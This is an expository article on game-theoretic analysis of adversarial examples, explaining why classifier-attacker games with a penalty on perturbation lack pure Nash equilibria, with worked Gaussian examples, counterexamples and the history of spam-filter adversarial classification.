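# Pure-strategy equilibria between classifiers and attackers who perturb inputs: when none exists, and when one does

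## What game do the classifier and the attacker play?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning system that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that the system mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they changed photographs by amounts that people can barely see. In one set of examples, an image classifier labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and others have broken a good number of them.

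The defender chooses the classifier, and the attacker chooses how to alter the inputs. Game theory treats them as two players, and the question is whether some pair of choices exists that neither would want to change. Two papers from 2020 give answers that seem to conflict. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, argue that no such pair of deterministic choices exists when altering inputs carries a penalty for the attacker. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, prove that a standard attack and a simple defence do form such a pair when the classifier is fixed and its boundary is locally flat. Comparing the two results requires knowing exactly what each player may choose, and when.

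### Classifiers and their errors

A binary classifier assigns one of two labels, +1 or −1, to every input. Each input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, so it is a point in a space with many dimensions. The classifiers here compute a score g(x) for the point x and output the sign of that score, h(x) = sgn g(x). The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary. The defender chooses a classifier from a set called the hypothesis class, which for Pinot and colleagues contains the sign of every continuous function.

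Labelled inputs come from a probability distribution. One can picture nature drawing the label Y first and then drawing the input X from the distribution that belongs to that label, μ₁ or μ₋₁. The classifier's error rate, or risk, is the probability that it gets the label wrong:

R(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y).

Someone who knew the whole distribution could minimise the error rate by choosing the more probable label at each point. This rule, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, still makes errors wherever the two classes overlap. Suppose the input is a single number, the two labels are equally likely, and the inputs follow bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at +1 for the positive class and at −1 for the negative. The Bayes-optimal classifier then puts its boundary at zero and errs on about 16% of inputs.

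### Perturbations and attack maps

The attacker adds a perturbation to the input before the classifier sees it. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may move any input. It stands in for the requirement that people not notice the change, which is much harder to define. Distance can mean Euclidean length or the largest change to any one coordinate. For CIFAR, a standard collection of small colour images, Pinot and colleagues give typical budgets of 0.4 to 0.8 in Euclidean length, or 0.031 per coordinate. The per-coordinate budget is about 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

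*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traces the damage done by such a small budget to the number of dimensions. Suppose a linear score is a weighted sum of n coordinates, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every coordinate by ε in its most harmful direction changes the score by εmn. This change grows with n, and an image has thousands of coordinates. The same reasoning gives a quick attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and moves each coordinate by ε according to the gradient's sign. With a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues drove a simple classifier to an error rate of 99.9%.

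FGSM perturbs one input at a time, but for the theory it helps to describe all of the attacker's moves together. An attack map φ is a pair of functions, φ₁ for inputs whose true label is +1 and φ₋₁ for inputs whose true label is −1. Each function sends a point x to a point at most ε away. There are two functions because the attacker knows the true label and wants to move positive inputs to where the classifier outputs −1 and negative inputs to where it outputs +1. Two inputs at the same point with different labels can therefore go to different places.

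Applied to every possible input, φ₁ turns the distribution μ₁ into a new one, which mathematicians call its pushforward and write φ₁#μ₁. So the attacker moves a whole distribution. In the example with the two bell curves, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can slide the positive curve left and the negative curve right until their centres sit at +0.5 and −0.5. The classifier with its boundary at zero now errs on about 31% of inputs instead of 16%. This error rate on moved inputs is the adversarial risk,

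R(h, φ) = P(h(φ_Y(X)) ≠ Y).

When the attack map is fixed, the defender has an ordinary classification problem on the distribution of moved inputs. The solution is roughly the Bayes-optimal classifier for that distribution rather than for the original one. This description is only rough because an attacker may move many inputs onto a single point or line, where probability densities no longer exist. Pinot and colleagues therefore prove a weaker property that holds even in that case. Within any part of the region that the defender's best classifier labels +1, the moved inputs are at least as likely to be truly positive as truly negative, and the reverse holds for the region labeled −1.

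Against a fixed classifier, the attacker can treat each input separately, looking for a point within ε of it that the classifier gets wrong. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) defines adversarial risk this way, as the average over inputs of the worst loss within distance ε. This definition assumes the attacker's best reply, whereas R(h, φ) is the risk under one particular attack φ, whether or not it is the best one.

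### Strategies and equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Here the players compete over the adversarial risk R(h, φ). The defender chooses h to make it small, and the attacker chooses φ to make it large.

A pure strategy is a single deterministic choice: one classifier for the defender, one attack map for the attacker. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, as when a defender draws one of several classifiers at random for each input. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's given strategy. A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of pure strategies, h* and φ*, each a best response to the other, so that

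R(h*, φ) ≤ R(h*, φ*) ≤ R(h, φ*)

for every attack map φ and every classifier h. The left-hand inequality means that the attacker cannot do more damage to h* by switching attacks, and the right-hand one that the defender cannot lower the risk under φ* by switching classifiers.

Many games have no pure-strategy equilibrium, and matching pennies is the standard example. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal it. Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins a penny from Even if they differ. If both show heads, Odd would do better with tails. If Odd switches, Even would do better with tails too, which would make Odd prefer heads again. In each of the four combinations, one player would gain by switching, so none is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each player shows heads with probability one half. Neither can then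 gain by changing strategy, because every reply earns zero on average.

The attacker and the defender of a classifier can cycle in the same way, with the attacker aiming at the current boundary and the defender moving the boundary in response. Whether they do depends on the rules of the game.

### The order of play

Suppose the attacker has to commit to an attack map first, and the defender sees it before choosing a classifier. The attacker can then secure a risk of sup_φ inf_h R(h, φ), where "sup" and "inf" stand for the highest and lowest values that a player can reach or approach. If the defender commits first and the attacker replies, the risk is inf_h sup_φ R(h, φ). The attacker never does worse by going second:

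sup_φ inf_h R(h, φ) ≤ inf_h sup_φ R(h, φ).

To prove the inequality, note that for any h and φ, the lowest risk the defender could reach against φ is at most R(h, φ), which is at most the highest risk the attacker could reach against h. Since this holds for every pair, it holds for the attacker's best φ and the defender's best h. The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the duality gap. In matching pennies, a player who must go first gets −1 and a player who goes second gets +1 (Osborne and Rubinstein 2001, *Lecture 12*), so the gap is as wide as the payoffs allow.

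Both orders of play occur in practice. An attacker with full access to a deployed classifier moves second. An attacker who prepares inputs without knowing which classifier they will meet moves first, and relies on transfer, the tendency of examples made against one network to fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues found that transferred examples can be much less effective. FGSM examples made against one network caused an error rate of 89.4% on that network, while examples made against a second, more robust network caused an error rate of only 40.9% on the first. On the more robust network, examples made against the first network caused a slightly higher error rate than examples made against the robust network itself, 19.6% compared with 17.9%. This does not contradict the inequality, which concerns the best possible attacks, because FGSM takes a single gradient step and may not find the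 best attack.

If a pure equilibrium exists, the game has the same value whether the attacker moves first or second. Suppose h* and φ* are best responses to each other. A defender who commits to h* loses at most R(h*, φ*), and an attacker who commits to φ* gets at least that much. The value with the attacker second is therefore no higher than the value with the attacker first, and it is never lower. The following payoffs, from the City, University of London lecture notes *Two player zero sum games*, give an example. The row player receives the number in the chosen cell from the column player.

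| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Row 2 | −10 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 | −5 |

Row 1 guarantees the row player at least 2, and column 3 ensures that the column player loses at most 2. Neither player has a reason to move away from that cell, and it doesn't matter who announces a choice first. Row 3 with column 3 is a second equilibrium with the same payoff. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that all equilibria of a zero-sum game give each player the same payoff, and that if a player's strategy from one equilibrium is combined with the opponent's strategy from another, the result is also an equilibrium.

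An equilibrium requires both equal values and, for each player, a strategy that attains the optimum. Such strategies always exist when each player has finitely many to choose from, but they may not exist here, because the defender chooses among infinitely many classifiers and the attacker among infinitely many maps. For example, suppose the defender names any number greater than zero and loses that amount, while the attacker has nothing to decide. Both values are zero, but there is no equilibrium, because the defender could always do better by naming half the number. Meunier and colleagues state that a pair of strategies in the adversarial game is an equilibrium if and only if the classifier attains the lowest worst-case risk, the attack attains the highest risk that the attacker can guarantee, and the two risks are equal. They state this for mixed strategies, and the argument for pure ones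 is the same.

The best-known existence theorem also does not apply directly, because the strategy sets are infinite. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has equal maximin and minimax values once both players may randomise. Extending this result to infinite games requires further assumptions. Even for finite games, the theorem does not guarantee a pure equilibrium, as matching pennies shows.

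### Minimax classifiers

A minimax classifier has the lowest possible risk against its own worst-case attack. It is the defender's best choice when the attacker moves second. Such a classifier can exist even when the game has no pure equilibrium, so proving that there is no pure equilibrium doesn't settle whether a deterministic minimax classifier exists. In matching pennies, for example, heads is a minimax choice for Even among the pure strategies, because both heads and tails lose one penny in the worst case, but the game has no pure equilibrium.

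The usual vocabulary blurs the difference between a minimax classifier and an equilibrium. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out what has become the standard account of adversarial training, in which an inner step searches for the most damaging perturbation of each training input and an outer step adjusts the network to lower the resulting loss. They call this a "saddle point" problem. In game theory a saddle point is an equilibrium, but Mądry and colleagues minimise the loss under the attacker's best reply. A network that minimises this loss is a minimax classifier, whether or not any attack forms an equilibrium with it.

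Which of the two matters to a defender depends on what the attacker can see. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, warn against playing an equilibrium strategy from a simultaneous game if the attacker can probe the model before acting. Their games need not be zero-sum. In a zero-sum game with a pure equilibrium, the defender could publish h* and lose nothing, which is a large part of why it matters whether such an equilibrium exists.

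### From spam filters to neural networks

Researchers treated classification as a game before the work on images began. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, dispute the common dating of the field to 2014 and trace it to spam filtering a decade earlier. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled a spammer who incurs a penalty for each feature of an email that he changes. They announced an equilibrium for the special case in which every change either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. They left the general question open and worked out one move and one counter-move. Brückner and Scheffer let the filter's designer commit first and the spammer respond. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied simultaneous moves and found conditions for a unique equilibrium, though only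 for classifiers of a restricted form. When Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, allowed the defender every possible classifier in a related game, they found that the defender had to randomise. Meanwhile, in 2013, Biggio's group used gradients to evade neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers, with malware detection in mind, and Szegedy and colleagues arrived at much the same method while trying to visualise what image networks had learned. In most of the work on images that followed, the attacker could move every input up to the budget without penalty. Pinot and colleagues added a penalty for moving inputs, as Dalvi and colleagues had done for spam.

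## Why is no deterministic pair stable when attacking has a cost?

An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can raise the error rate from 16% to 31% by sliding the two bell curves towards each other, but this moves every input. Most of these moves don't change whether the classifier is right. A positive input moved from 3 to 2.5 is still classified correctly, and one moved from −1 to −1.5 was already misclassified. The attacker could reach the same error rate by moving only the 15% of inputs that start on the correct side of the boundary and within 0.5 of it.

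Pinot and colleagues think it is unrealistic for an attacker to make all these unnecessary moves. For example, such an attacker would have to alter every image that a self-driving car's camera might receive on any trip. They therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff, and their Theorem 1 states that, with this penalty, no classifier and attack map form a pure Nash equilibrium.

### The game with a penalty

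In the penalised game, the attacker tries to maximise, and the defender to minimise,

R(h, φ) − λΩ(φ).

The first term is the adversarial risk. Ω(φ) measures how much the attack map moves the inputs, and the weight λ, which lies strictly between 0 and 1, sets the price of moving them. Pinot and colleagues study two penalties:

Ω_mass(φ) = P(φ_Y(X) ≠ X)

Ω_norm(φ) = E‖X − φ_Y(X)‖.

The mass penalty is the share of inputs that the attacker moves, regardless of how far each input moves. It represents a limit on how many queries the attacker can send to the classifier. The norm penalty is the average distance moved, with unmoved inputs counting as zero. Carlini and Wagner's well-known attack on neural networks uses a penalty of this kind.

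With the two bell curves and λ = 0.1, an attacker who slides every input by 0.5 causes a risk of 0.309 and incurs a mass penalty of 0.1 or a norm penalty of 0.05. Moving only the 15% of inputs that it helps to move, and only as far as the boundary, causes the same risk but lowers the mass penalty to 0.015 and the norm penalty to 0.004. The attacker's net gain (risk minus penalty) therefore rises from 0.209 to 0.294 under the mass penalty and from 0.259 to 0.305 under the norm penalty.

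The budget ε is still a hard limit on every move, and Pinot and colleagues assume it is less than 1. Turning a correct answer into an error gains the attacker 1 for that input. The mass penalty reduces this gain by λ, and the norm penalty reduces it by at most λε. Both amounts are below 1, so an attack that works is always worth making.

The theorem also assumes that the defender may choose the sign of any continuous function and that both classes have full support, which means that each class has some probability of producing an input in every region of the input space. Bell curves have this property because their tails never reach zero. By convention, a score of exactly zero counts as an error whatever the true label. Under these conditions, the game has no pure Nash equilibrium with either penalty, for any λ between 0 and 1.

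The penalty need not weaken the attacker noticeably, because λ can be arbitrarily small. With λ = 0.001, all the unnecessary moves in the slide together reduce the attacker's payoff by less than a thousandth. Even this small loss gives the attacker a reason not to make them. When λ is zero, the attacker has no such reason, and an equilibrium can exist.

Summaries of the theorem sometimes omit the penalty for attacking. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) states the theorem for deterministic strategies without mentioning the penalty. It cites the theorem alongside Pydi and Jog's finding of an approximate pure equilibrium in binary classification, and describes the literature as "apparently conflicting". Meunier and colleagues specify that the 2020 findings concern "regularized adversaries", meaning attackers who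 incur a penalty.

### The attacker's best response

Suppose the defender fixes a classifier h with score g. Both penalties are averages over inputs, so the attacker can still treat each input separately. Moving a positive input from x to z contributes 1 if g(z) ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise, minus the penalty for that move.

The attackable band on the positive side is the set of points that h labels +1 and that the attacker can move to the other side within the budget. For the bell curves with the boundary at zero, the band runs from 0 to 0.5. The attacker's best move for a positive input depends on whether the input starts in this band.

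| Where the positive input x starts | Best move under the mass penalty | Best move under the norm penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the classifier already gets it wrong | Leave it (payoff 1) | Leave it (payoff 1) |
| In the attackable band, at distance d from the boundary | Move it to any point within ε that the classifier gets wrong (payoff 1 − λ) | Move it to the nearest point on the boundary (payoff 1 − λd) |
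| On the correct side, out of reach of the boundary | Leave it (payoff 0) | Leave it (payoff 0) |

The attacker already gets 1, the maximum for any input, from an input that the classifier gets wrong, so moving it would only add a penalty. Moving an input that is out of reach would also only add a penalty, because that input cannot become an error. In the band, the attacker gets 0 by leaving an input alone and more than 0 by attacking it successfully. The rules for negative inputs are the mirror image.

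Under the norm penalty the attacker stops at the boundary, because a score of zero already counts as an error and going farther would increase the penalty. Because g is continuous, the set of points with g ≤ 0 includes its own edge, so there is a nearest point. A curved boundary may have several nearest points, and the attacker can choose any of them. Under the mass penalty the attacker has many best responses, because every landing point within reach carries the same penalty.

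Pinot and colleagues expect the two kinds of attack to look similar in practice. Finding the nearest boundary point exactly is hard when the boundary is irregular or the inputs have many dimensions, so a real attacker would accept a point close to the boundary, which may lie slightly beyond it. The norm-penalty result also requires a distance that comes from an inner product, as Euclidean distance does. The mass-penalty result doesn't, because the attacker only needs to know whether an input has moved.

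Adding up the payoffs gives the attacker's best total against h. Under the mass penalty it is

R(h) + (1 − λ)B(h),

where R(h) is the error rate without an attack and B(h) is the share of inputs that start in the attackable band on their own class's side. The attacker collects the errors that h makes anyway, then adds one error for each input in the band and subtracts λ for moving it. Under the norm penalty the total is R(h) + B(h) minus λ times the average distance moved.

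### The defender's best response

The penalty depends only on the attack map, so a given attack's penalty lowers every classifier's risk by the same amount. The defender therefore needs to compare only the classifiers' errors and, as before, should give each region the label that is more common there after the attack.

Pinot and colleagues prove that every best response has this property by supposing that one does not. Let h be a best response that labels some region C as +1, although negative inputs are more likely than positive ones to be in C after the attack. Change the label of C to −1 and leave the rest of the classifier alone. The positive inputs in C become errors and the negative inputs in C become correct, so the risk changes by

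P(Y = +1 and φ_Y(X) is in C) − P(Y = −1 and φ_Y(X) is in C).

This difference is negative, so the new classifier does better than h, which contradicts the assumption that h was a best response. The same reasoning applies to a region labelled −1 where positive inputs are more common.

These probabilities take into account how common each class is overall. If 90% of inputs are positive, the positive label can be more probable in a region even where the negative class, taken by itself, has the higher density.

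### Why the two best responses never match

Let h be any classifier with a decision boundary, and let φ be any best response to it. Before the attack, the attackable band on the positive side contains inputs from both classes, because both classes have full support.

The attack then moves every positive input in the band out of it, across the boundary under the mass penalty and onto the boundary under the norm penalty. The attacker leaves all other positive inputs where they are, because those farther inside the positive region can't reach the boundary and those on the negative side are already misclassified. After the attack, the probability of a positive input in the band is therefore zero.

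The negative inputs that started in the band are still there. The classifier labels them +1, which is already an error, so the attacker has no reason to move them. Full support guarantees that their probability is greater than zero. In the notation for moved distributions,

φ₁#μ₁(band) = 0 < φ₋₁#μ₋₁(band).

So h labels the band +1 even though every input in it is now negative. The defender would lower the risk by relabelling the band −1, so h is not a best response to φ. This holds for any classifier h with a boundary and any best response φ to it, so no such pair is an equilibrium. The argument does not apply to a classifier that gives every input the same label, because it has no attackable band.

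The proof doesn't require negative inputs to be common in the band. Even if positive inputs outnumbered them a million to one before the attack, no positive inputs remain there afterwards. The share of each class in the whole population doesn't matter either, because zero multiplied by any share is still zero.

Relabelling the band often gains the defender more than the proof requires. Under the mass penalty, the negative inputs that the attacker pushes over the boundary land in this band. Labelling the band −1 therefore corrects both the errors that h made there without an attack and all the errors that the attack caused on the negative class.

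The penalty matters to the proof because it deters the attacker from making some moves. Without it, the attacker could bring positive inputs from deeper inside the positive region into the band, replacing those that had left. The defender might then have no reason to relabel the band.

### The bell curves in numbers

Pinot and colleagues illustrate the argument with a drawing of two bell curves but give no error rates. The calculation below is this reference's own. It uses the same two bell curves, centred at +1 and −1, with the same budget of 0.5, and counts errors without the penalty. Φ(t) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve, centred at 0, falls below t.

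With the threshold at 0 and no attack, the error rate is Φ(−1) = 0.159.

The attacker's best response moves the positive inputs between 0 and 0.5 to the negative side, and the negative inputs between −0.5 and 0 to the positive side. The classifier now misclassifies every positive input that started below 0.5 and every negative input that started above −0.5. These inputs make up a fraction Φ(−0.5) of each class, so the error rate rises to 0.309.

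Suppose the defender moves the threshold to 0.5, which relabels the positive-side band as −1, and the attacker keeps the same attack map. The error rate for positive inputs stays at 0.309, because the inputs that the attacker moved across zero are still misclassified and those above 0.5, which never moved, are still correct. The only negative inputs still misclassified are those that started above 0.5, which happens with probability Φ(−1.5) = 0.067. The average of the two error rates is 0.188.

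The defender has cut the error rate by 0.121. About 0.075 of this comes from negative inputs that the attacker had moved across zero. The other 0.046 comes from negative inputs that were in the band from the start, which are the ones the proof relies on.

The attacker can now move positive inputs between 0.5 and 1 below the new threshold of 0.5, and negative inputs between 0 and 0.5 above it. The classifier then mislabels every positive input that started below 1, which is half of them, and every negative input that started above 0, which is 15.9% of them. The error rate is the average of 0.5 and 0.159, which is 0.329.

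If the defender then moves the threshold back to 0, the new attack does no damage, and the error rate falls to 0.159, the same as with no attack. The positive inputs it moved are still above 0, and the negative inputs it moved started above 0, where the classifier would have got them wrong anyway. The attacker's best response is to aim at 0 again, which brings both players back to where they started.

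| | Attack aimed at 0 | Attack aimed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 0.309 | 0.159 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.329 |

The table has the same structure as matching pennies. The attacker wants the attack to match the threshold and the defender wants them to differ, so in every cell one player would gain by switching. Including the mass penalty would subtract 0.150λ from the first column and 0.142λ from the second, which changes neither player's preferences when λ is between 0 and 1. The table only rules out an equilibrium among these four choices. The theorem is needed to rule out other thresholds and more complicated classifiers.

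The worst-case figures agree with a general formula for classifiers on a line. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, expresses the error rate under the best attack by extending the region where each class is in error by ε on each side. For a threshold t and the two bell curves, this gives

½Φ(t + ε − 1) + ½Φ(ε − t − 1).

Putting in t = 0 gives 0.309, and t = 0.5 gives 0.329.

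The formula also helps explain why a move that works against a fixed attack can fail against an attacker who adapts. If the defender moves the threshold slightly to the right of 0 and the attacker adapts, the defender starts misclassifying some positive inputs near 0.5 and stops misclassifying some negative inputs near −0.5. The two densities are equal at those points, so the losses and gains cancel for a small enough move. This matches Frank's condition for the best boundary, which compares the two densities at a distance ε on either side of it. Against the fixed attack, no positive inputs lie just to the right of 0, so any small move to the right is an improvement.

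### The defender's exact best response

Moving the threshold helps the defender against the first attack, but it isn't the best response. Suppose the attacker incurs the mass penalty and moves each input in the two bands by the full 0.5. The positive inputs between 0 and 0.5 move to between −0.5 and 0, and the negative inputs between −0.5 and 0 move to between 0 and 0.5. The left interval then contains only positive inputs, and the right interval only negative ones.

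The defender should therefore swap the labels of both intervals. The resulting classifier outputs −1 below −0.5, +1 between −0.5 and 0, −1 between 0 and 0.5, and +1 above 0.5. It is still the sign of a continuous function that crosses zero three times. It misclassifies only positive-class inputs below −0.5 and negative-class inputs above 0.5, so its error rate is Φ(−1.5) = 0.067.

This is less than half the error rate without an attack. The attacker uses the true label to decide which way to move an input, so a defender who knows the attack map can determine the label from the moved input's position.

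The striped classifier does much worse once the attacker responds to it. Each inner stripe is only 0.5 wide, so an input in one of them is never more than 0.5 from a region with the opposite label. The attacker can cause an error on every positive input below 1 and every negative input above −1. These are half of each class, so the error rate is 0.5, the same as for a classifier that gives every input the same label. Frank proves that for data on a line with probability densities, there is always a classifier with the lowest possible worst-case error whose intervals are all longer than 2ε, which is 1 in this example.

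A defender who must announce a classifier first does best here by keeping the threshold at 0. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove that for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same spread, the ordinary Bayes-optimal classifier, which here has its threshold at 0, also has the lowest worst-case error. Moving the threshold to 0.5 lowers the defender's error until the attacker adapts, but the error then rises to 0.329, compared with 0.309 for a threshold of 0.

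The mass penalty doesn't change this choice. The share of inputs in the attackable bands is the difference between the worst-case error rate and the ordinary one. Substituting it into the formula for the attacker's best total gives

λ × (error rate without an attack) + (1 − λ) × (worst-case error rate).

The threshold at 0 minimises both error rates, so it minimises this weighted average for every λ between 0 and 1. It is a minimax classifier in the penalised game. The game still has no pure equilibrium, because whenever the attacker plays a best response to this threshold, some other classifier does better against that attack.

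### Spam filters that go in circles

Dalvi and colleagues found much the same behaviour in spam filtering sixteen years earlier. Their spammer disguises a message only if the filter would otherwise block it and the cheapest successful disguise costs no more than getting the message through is worth. These messages correspond to the attackable band. The filter then recalculates how likely each message is to be spam, given how the spammer disguises messages.

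In one experiment, the spammer could add words to a message at a cost of one unit per word and gained 20 units for each spam message that got through. The test collection, from a linguistics mailing list, contained 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages when there was no attack and all 481 once the spammer began adding words. A filter that took the spammer's strategy into account missed 93.

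The second filter also blocked no legitimate messages, while the standard filter had blocked two. Dalvi and colleagues explain that the spammer rarely sends spam unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is now more likely to be legitimate. This is the relabelling step in the nonexistence proof. The attack has removed the spam from a region that the filter treats as spam and left the legitimate messages there.

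When the two sides kept responding to each other, play never settled. The spammer first added words that are typical of legitimate mail. The filter learned that these words now appeared in spam, so the spammer switched to others. The abandoned words then became typical of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's average score alternated between two values.

That simulation alone doesn't prove that no equilibrium exists, because players who keep responding to each other can fail to reach an equilibrium even when there is one. The simulation also used an approximation, since the spammer treated each new filter as a simple one that judges words independently. Dalvi and colleagues announced an equilibrium for unit-cost changes, and such a cost works like the mass penalty. Their result doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because they do not claim that the equilibrium strategies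 are pure, and their game has a finite set of messages and a spammer who can alter only spam.

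## What does the nonexistence proof assume, and what follows from it?

Theorem 1 covers any two classes with full support, but its proof also needs a condition that the theorem omits. The decisive step relabels the attackable band, so the band must contain some inputs of the opposite class. There is no band if the classifier gives every input the same label or if the attacker can't reach its boundary. In both cases a pure equilibrium can exist, and two small examples are enough to check this.

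### Two games that have a pure equilibrium

Suppose that 90% of inputs are positive and that positive and negative inputs follow the same bell curve, so an input's position gives no information about its label. Let the defender label everything +1, which is the sign of the constant score g = 1, and let the attacker move nothing. The error rate is 10%, because the classifier mislabels all the negative inputs and no others.

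Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a pure equilibrium. The attacker cannot turn a positive input into an error, because the classifier labels no point −1, and the negative inputs are already misclassified. Moving an input would only add a penalty. The defender faces unmoved inputs, and at every point the positive label is nine times as likely as the negative one, so no classifier has an error rate below 10%. Both classes have full support, the score is continuous, and the reasoning holds for either penalty and for every λ between 0 and 1. Under Theorem 1, this game should have no pure equilibrium.

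The two distributions don't have to be identical. Suppose the positive bell curve has the same centre as the negative one but is twice as wide. The negative density is then twice the positive density at the centre and less than twice everywhere else. If positive inputs are at least twice as common as negative ones, +1 is the better label everywhere, and the same pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

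In the second example the classifier does have a boundary. Pinot and colleagues allow the input space to be any set of points on which both classes have full support, and their attacker must keep every input inside it. Suppose the inputs lie between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3, and the attacker can move each one by at most 0.5. The two labels are equally common. The right-hand interval holds 80% of the positive inputs, the left-hand interval holds 80% of the negative ones, and each class is evenly spread within each interval. The classifier sgn(x) errs on 20% of inputs, the lowest possible rate without an attack. The intervals are 2 apart, so the attacker can't cause new errors and does best to move nothing, which makes this pair a pure equilibrium too.

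A gap wider than ε is enough for this, because the attacker can only move an input to another point in the input space. If the attacker could also move an input into the gap, the boundary would have to be more than ε from both intervals, so the gap would have to be wider than 2ε. The gap in the example is wider than 2ε.

### The condition that repairs the theorem

In both examples the attacker leaves every input unchanged. The attacker also does this in every pure equilibrium of the penalised game. To see why, suppose the attacker's best response moves some positive inputs. These inputs land either on points the classifier labels −1 or on the boundary.

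- If they land on points labelled −1, those points are in the attackable band on the negative side. The attacker has moved all the negative inputs out of that band, so the defender would gain by relabelling it.
- If they land on the boundary, the score there is zero, which counts as an error for both classes. The defender can raise the score slightly everywhere. This corrects the positive inputs that have landed there, and the number of negative inputs it sacrifices can be as small as the defender likes.

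The defender would switch in either case, and the same reasoning applies to negative inputs. So a pure equilibrium exists exactly when some classifier has the lowest possible error rate on unmoved inputs and the attacker cannot raise that rate.

Two conditions, together with full support, rule this out. First, each label must be the more probable one in some part of the input space, so that no constant classifier is Bayes-optimal. Second, no gap of width ε or more may divide the input space. Every classifier with a boundary then has a band containing both classes, and Theorem 1 holds.

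The two bell curves centred at +1 and −1 satisfy both conditions, even if 90% of inputs are positive, since the Bayes-optimal boundary then moves only from 0 to about −1.1. The first condition holds in practice because nobody trains a classifier for a task where the best policy is to give the same answer every time. Digital images satisfy the second condition because, although pixels take only 256 brightness values, neighbouring values are one step apart and the usual budget is about eight steps. The second condition can fail for data that come in whole units, such as word counts from emails. Any two different inputs are then at least 1 apart, so with a budget below 1, which Pinot and colleagues assume, the attacker cannot change any input.

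The later paper *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) states the theorem more cautiously, citing it for the claim that the deterministic game "does not always have" a pure equilibrium. That wording fits both examples, although it doesn't mention the penalty.

### What full support contributes

Without full support, the band may contain no inputs of the opposite class, and an equilibrium can exist even when both labels are useful. Meunier and colleagues consider two classes that are more than 2ε apart and a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearer class. An input that moves by ε is still nearer to its own class, so the adversarial risk is zero. An attacker who is penalized for moving inputs would then move none, which gives a pure equilibrium. Pydi and Jog add in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) that an adversarial risk of zero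 is possible only if the classes are at least 2ε apart.

Taken literally, full support is hard to believe of photographs, because it would mean that an image that truly shows a cat has some chance of looking like any given picture of a dog. But the theorem's conclusion doesn't need an assumption this strong. Suppose positive inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, negative inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, the labels are equally common and the budget is 0.25. A threshold at 0 makes no errors without an attack. The positive-side band contains no negative inputs, so the original proof does not apply. Under the norm penalty, the attacker moves every input within 0.25 of the threshold onto it. A defender who then shifts the threshold slightly to the left correctly classifies all the positive inputs among them, which are 12.5% of all inputs. There is no equilibrium here either, because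 the attacker can cause errors in the only classifier that is optimal without an attack.

### Does an attacker lose by committing first?

Pinot and colleagues draw two consequences from the theorem. The first is that the duality gap is always strictly positive:

sup_φ inf_h [R(h, φ) − λΩ(φ)] < inf_h sup_φ [R(h, φ) − λΩ(φ)].

They call this "no free lunch for transferable attacks" and conclude that an attack designed to succeed against any classifier cannot be as good as one tailored to a known classifier.

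The two values can be equal even when no equilibrium exists, because one player may have no strategy that reaches the optimum. An example is the game where the defender names a positive number and does better the smaller it is. Theorem 1 therefore implies a strict inequality between the values only if both optima are attained.

There are reasons to doubt that an optimal classifier exists under attack. Without an attacker, one can build the Bayes-optimal classifier a point at a time, choosing the more probable label at each. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) explains why this fails under attack. The loss at a point then depends on the labels all around it, so a proof that an optimal classifier exists has to deal with the whole input space at once. Counting a score of zero as an error adds another difficulty. Classifiers with scores of 1, 1/2,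 1/3 and so on at a positive input all label it correctly, but their limit has a score of zero and gets it wrong. A sequence of ever better classifiers can therefore have a limit that is worse than all of them. Meunier and colleagues, who allow both players to randomise, guarantee an optimal classifier when the set of classifiers is compact and the loss cannot jump upwards in the limit. Counting a score of zero as an error violates the second condition.

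An attack map sends each labelled input to a single place. This limits the attacker, because the best plan against an unknown classifier may be to send half of the inputs at a point one way and half the other way. A map can get closer to an even split by alternating between the two destinations on thinner and thinner slices of the input space, but it never reaches one.

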